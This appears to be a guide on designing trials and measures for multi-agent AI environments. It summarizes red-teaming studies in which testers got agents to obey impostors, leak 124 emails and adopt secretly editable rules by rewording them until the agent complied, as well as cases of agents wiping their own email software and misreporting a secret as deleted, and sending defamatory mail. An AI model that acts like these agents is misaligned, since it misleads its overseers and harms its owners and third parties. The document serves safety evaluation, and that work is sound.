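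Agents shouldn't know when a trial will end. *Theory of Scene* (2026) points out that in a fishing game with a known number of rounds, the best strategy is to empty the lake just before the end. An operator who saw this in a trial might blame the rules for behavior that wouldn't occur in an environment with no closing date.

The operator should add agents in steps because trouble can rise faster than the number of agents. Going from 100 agents to 200 raises the number of pairs that could come into conflict from 4,950 to 19,900. Lee and colleagues warn that a turn-taking system that works perfectly for a few agents may break down with many. The operator should write down its limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to make excuses for a bad month.

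### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the closed trial. The researchers set up six agents, four built on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with permission to run commands, an email account, storage, and access to the chat service Discord. The agents also kept memory files and could rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break them in any way they liked.

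The study describes eleven failures. Several agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a sensitive number on request but disclosed it as part of a longer document. Ten large emails put a mail server out of action. Two agents told to answer each other talked for about an hour before they stopped. One agent accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted its own memory files.

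Failures also spread from one agent to another. A tester persuaded an agent to adopt rules that the tester could secretly edit, and the agent then shared them with another agent without being asked.

In five more cases the agents resisted the attack. One refused to spread a malicious message to other agents, and also rejected more than 14 variations of a trick that relied on fake signs of authority. Another refused to alter stored emails, although it was technically able to. But some of these successes were shaky. Two agents correctly dismissed a man who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. They then checked by asking the Discord account he had said was stolen, so if his story had been true, they would have trusted the impostor. An operator should therefore read the logs of failed attacks as well as successful ones.

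Testers also need time and freedom to adapt. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agent with the editable rules refused to follow harmful additions about half the time, but the tester kept rewording them until it complied in every case. A fixed list of test messages would have made that agent look much safer than it was.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and did not record every unsuccessful attack. They also ignored the security advice for the software they used, which warns against letting untrusted people message an agent. Better-protected agents might have resisted more of the attacks. But an operator can't make every deployer follow such advice, so it should expect some agents to arrive this poorly protected.

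The trial wasn't fully closed either. In a later test, an agent sent a defamatory message about an invented person to its real email contacts, and people were asking about it within minutes. An operator's trial should use fake mail and fake money and have no internet connection.

### Why a world counts as one observation

A closed trial can show that a failure is possible. To estimate how often failures happen, the operator has to count independent observations, and agents that influence each other aren't independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network test that records a million packets in a single run, which is one experiment observed a million times. Similarly, ten agents in one simulated town count as one independent observation, because one arsonist among them can change what the other nine do.

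*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) measured this effect in groups of eight copies of one model. Each copy received a short private brief about how to divide a budget. Some groups then talked for 30 rounds, while others never interacted. All the agents answered a personality questionnaire before and after. The answers changed more among agents that had talked, although the questions had nothing to do with budgets.

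About three quarters of the extra change also appeared in agents that had spent the same number of turns writing to themselves. So an operator who sees agents change during a trial shouldn't assume they learned the new behaviour from their neighbours. Running some agents alone for comparison would help separate the neighbours' influence from the effect of writing for that many turns.

Even in the groups whose agents resembled each other most, eight agents provided about as much information as four independent ones. In some groups, the agents did not resemble each other at all. Counting a whole world as one observation therefore wastes some information, but it is still the safer choice because an operator rarely knows how much its agents have influenced each other. Agents that can rob each other probably influence each other more than agents discussing a budget.

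### What 60 clean runs can show

Suppose an operator runs 60 separate copies of its environment and sees no serious violation in any of them. If the true chance of a serious violation in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.05. A true rate of 5% would therefore still produce a clean record about one time in 20, and the operator can't confidently rule it out. As a shortcut, statisticians use the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of clean runs:

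3 ÷ 60 = 0.05

The shortcut is too crude for very small numbers, so the table gives exact figures.

| Clean runs | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

An operator who ran a single world with 60 agents would be in the first row, because one early incident could have set off all the others. Published simulations often have few runs. *The Energy Society* (2026), which studies agents competing to survive, used five runs per setting and found large differences between them. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) had more, with 30 runs of a simulated forum, each covering 30 days.

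If each run covers 15 days, or about 24 runs a year, a rate of 5% per run gives a 71% chance of at least one serious violation in a year. If the operator's checks miss half of all serious violations, the upper limit doubles to about 10% per run. A single violation in 60 runs would raise the limit from 5% to about 8%.

All of this holds only if the trial resembles the real environment. If no agent in the trial has anything to gain from theft, 60 runs without theft provide very little evidence about theft in a market.

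### Comparing two sets of rules

To compare two sets of rules, an operator can make eight copies of a world with the same starting conditions and mix of agents, then apply the new rules to four chosen at random and the old rules to the rest. Suppose the worlds with the old rules have 14, 9, 22 and 11 violations, and those with the new rules have 6, 8, 3 and 7. There are 70 ways to choose four worlds out of eight, and only 2 of them put the four lowest counts in one group and the four highest in the other. If the rules made no difference, the probability of such a split would therefore be 2 ÷ 70, or about 3%.

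With three worlds on each side, there are only 20 possible choices, so the probability cannot fall below 10%, however large the difference is. Zheng and colleagues faced this limit in one of their tests and treated the result as exploratory.

It would be cheaper to put half of the agents in one world under the new rules, but this can give the wrong answer. Suppose ten agents share a queue that can finish 100 jobs an hour but slows down badly when they overload it:

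| Who has a cap on requests | Jobs finished by each capped agent | Jobs finished by each uncapped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 2 |
| Everyone | 10 | – |
| Five of the ten | 0.5 | 5.5 |

In the last row, the uncapped agents still overload the queue and take most of its places. This makes the cap look very harmful, although applying it to everyone would make all ten agents five times as productive. The comparison can also understate a rule's effect. If stricter rules for half of the agents stop an arsonist, the town becomes safer for the other half too, so the two groups differ little.

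Assigning by deployer is good enough for a measure that mainly affects the agent that sees it, such as a notice like the one in Matias's trial.

After opening, the operator may have only one world. The operator can divide it into regions with little traffic between them and choose at random which regions get the new rules. The operator could also choose at random which weeks the new rules apply, but this works badly for penalties such as bans, whose effects last longer than a week.

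### Measures that can improve while conditions worsen

The operator should follow several measures at once, because any one of them can mislead.

| Measure | How it can improve while conditions worsen | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per active participant | One deployer adds 1,000 harmless agents, or the victims leave | Also count harm per deployer and in total |
| Wrongly penalised agents | Deployers stop appealing because they think it is pointless | Review a random sample of penalties that nobody appealed |
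| Time to detection | The operator never finds the slowest violations, so they don't enter the average | Plant test violations and count those that nobody finds |
| Returning offenders | Banned deployers get better at hiding behind new accounts | Investigate a random sample of new accounts |
| Departures of bystanders | The people who minded most have already gone | Follow each month's newcomers separately, and ask leavers why they left |

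High activity doesn't show that an environment is healthy. In Emergence World, the mixed town had the most public writing and the busiest trade between agents, yet seven of its ten agents died.

The figures should come from the server's records, not from agents' reports. An agent in *Agents of Chaos* wiped its own email software to protect a secret and reported that the secret was deleted, but the email containing it was still in the mailbox.

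Software that judges conduct from text needs checking against the same records. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search for deception, and it flagged 28 cases in the mixed town. The records confirmed 12, contradicted 7 and were inconclusive on the other 9. The model had sometimes flagged agents as lying when they truthfully reported a theft or a fire. An operator that used the model's count as a measure of harm would sometimes have recorded more harm because honest agents reported a crime.

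### Whether societies of agents collapse suddenly

These measurements are of limited use if an environment can fail before anyone has time to react. On Emergence AI's website, Akkil and colleagues claim that societies of agents reach tipping points, where coordination "collapses instantly into total dysfunction", rather than declining gradually. They conclude that watching for trouble and then stepping in may be too slow.

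The researchers' own data show that the towns ended up in very different conditions, but not that they changed suddenly. Crimes in the Gemini town rose in a nearly straight line for 15 days. In the Grok town, which lasted only four days, crimes mounted rapidly before it collapsed. Anyone watching the GPT-5 Mini agents' energy fall could have predicted their deaths.

Akkil and colleagues are more hopeful in their paper on the experiment. They note that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and they call early warning "a tractable target". But early differences between five towns are easy to find once you know how each one ended. A warning at the end of that week would also have come too late for the Grok town.

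*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for tipping points. The researchers simulated communities of 25 agents that had to work for scarce resources, and used instructions to strengthen or weaken particular values. Communities above a certain size tended to recover from losses, while smaller ones tended to die out. The stable size of an ordinary community was 19 agents above this threshold, but when the researchers removed benevolence, it was about 5 above. Outcomes also worsened abruptly once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence.

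This gives operators another reason to grow in steps, because a few more agents of the wrong kind could have a far larger effect than the previous few. Zhang and colleagues caution that they designed the setting as a stress test and that the exact thresholds depend on the model. An environment where agents can't die or run out of food may have no such threshold.

*Theory of Scene* describes the clearest example of a sudden collapse. In some runs of a shared-resource game, agents took almost exactly half the stock, the sustainable amount, in each ordinary round, then took nearly all of it in a single round. An operator watching the stock would have seen nothing wrong before that round.

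Warning signs have a mixed record elsewhere. Systems close to a tipping point often recover more slowly from small disturbances, and Zhang and colleagues' fragile communities settled more slowly. But *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that this kind of signal didn't help in practice to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's early uncertainty didn't predict whether it would fail a long research task. Retrying after the agent had finished worked better than intervening halfway.

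A proper test of Emergence AI's claim would need many more worlds:

1. Define collapse in advance, for example as half of the agents becoming inactive within a day.
2. Run a large number of separate worlds, and use half of them to choose a warning sign.
3. In the other half, record how often the sign appears before a collapse, how long before, and how often it is a false alarm.
4. Whenever the sign appears, decide at random whether to intervene.

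The claim would be right if most collapses came without warning, or if intervening saved hardly any worlds. If collapses are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good warning sign, so the intervention has to be mild enough for the operator to use often, such as pausing new admissions.

Until somebody runs such a test, operators should assume that some failures will happen too fast for a moderator to stop. In the resource game, a limit on how much anyone could take in one round would have prevented the collapse even if nobody had predicted it. The server could also automatically pause withdrawals when a shared stock falls by more than, say, a fifth in an hour, until a person has reviewed the drop.
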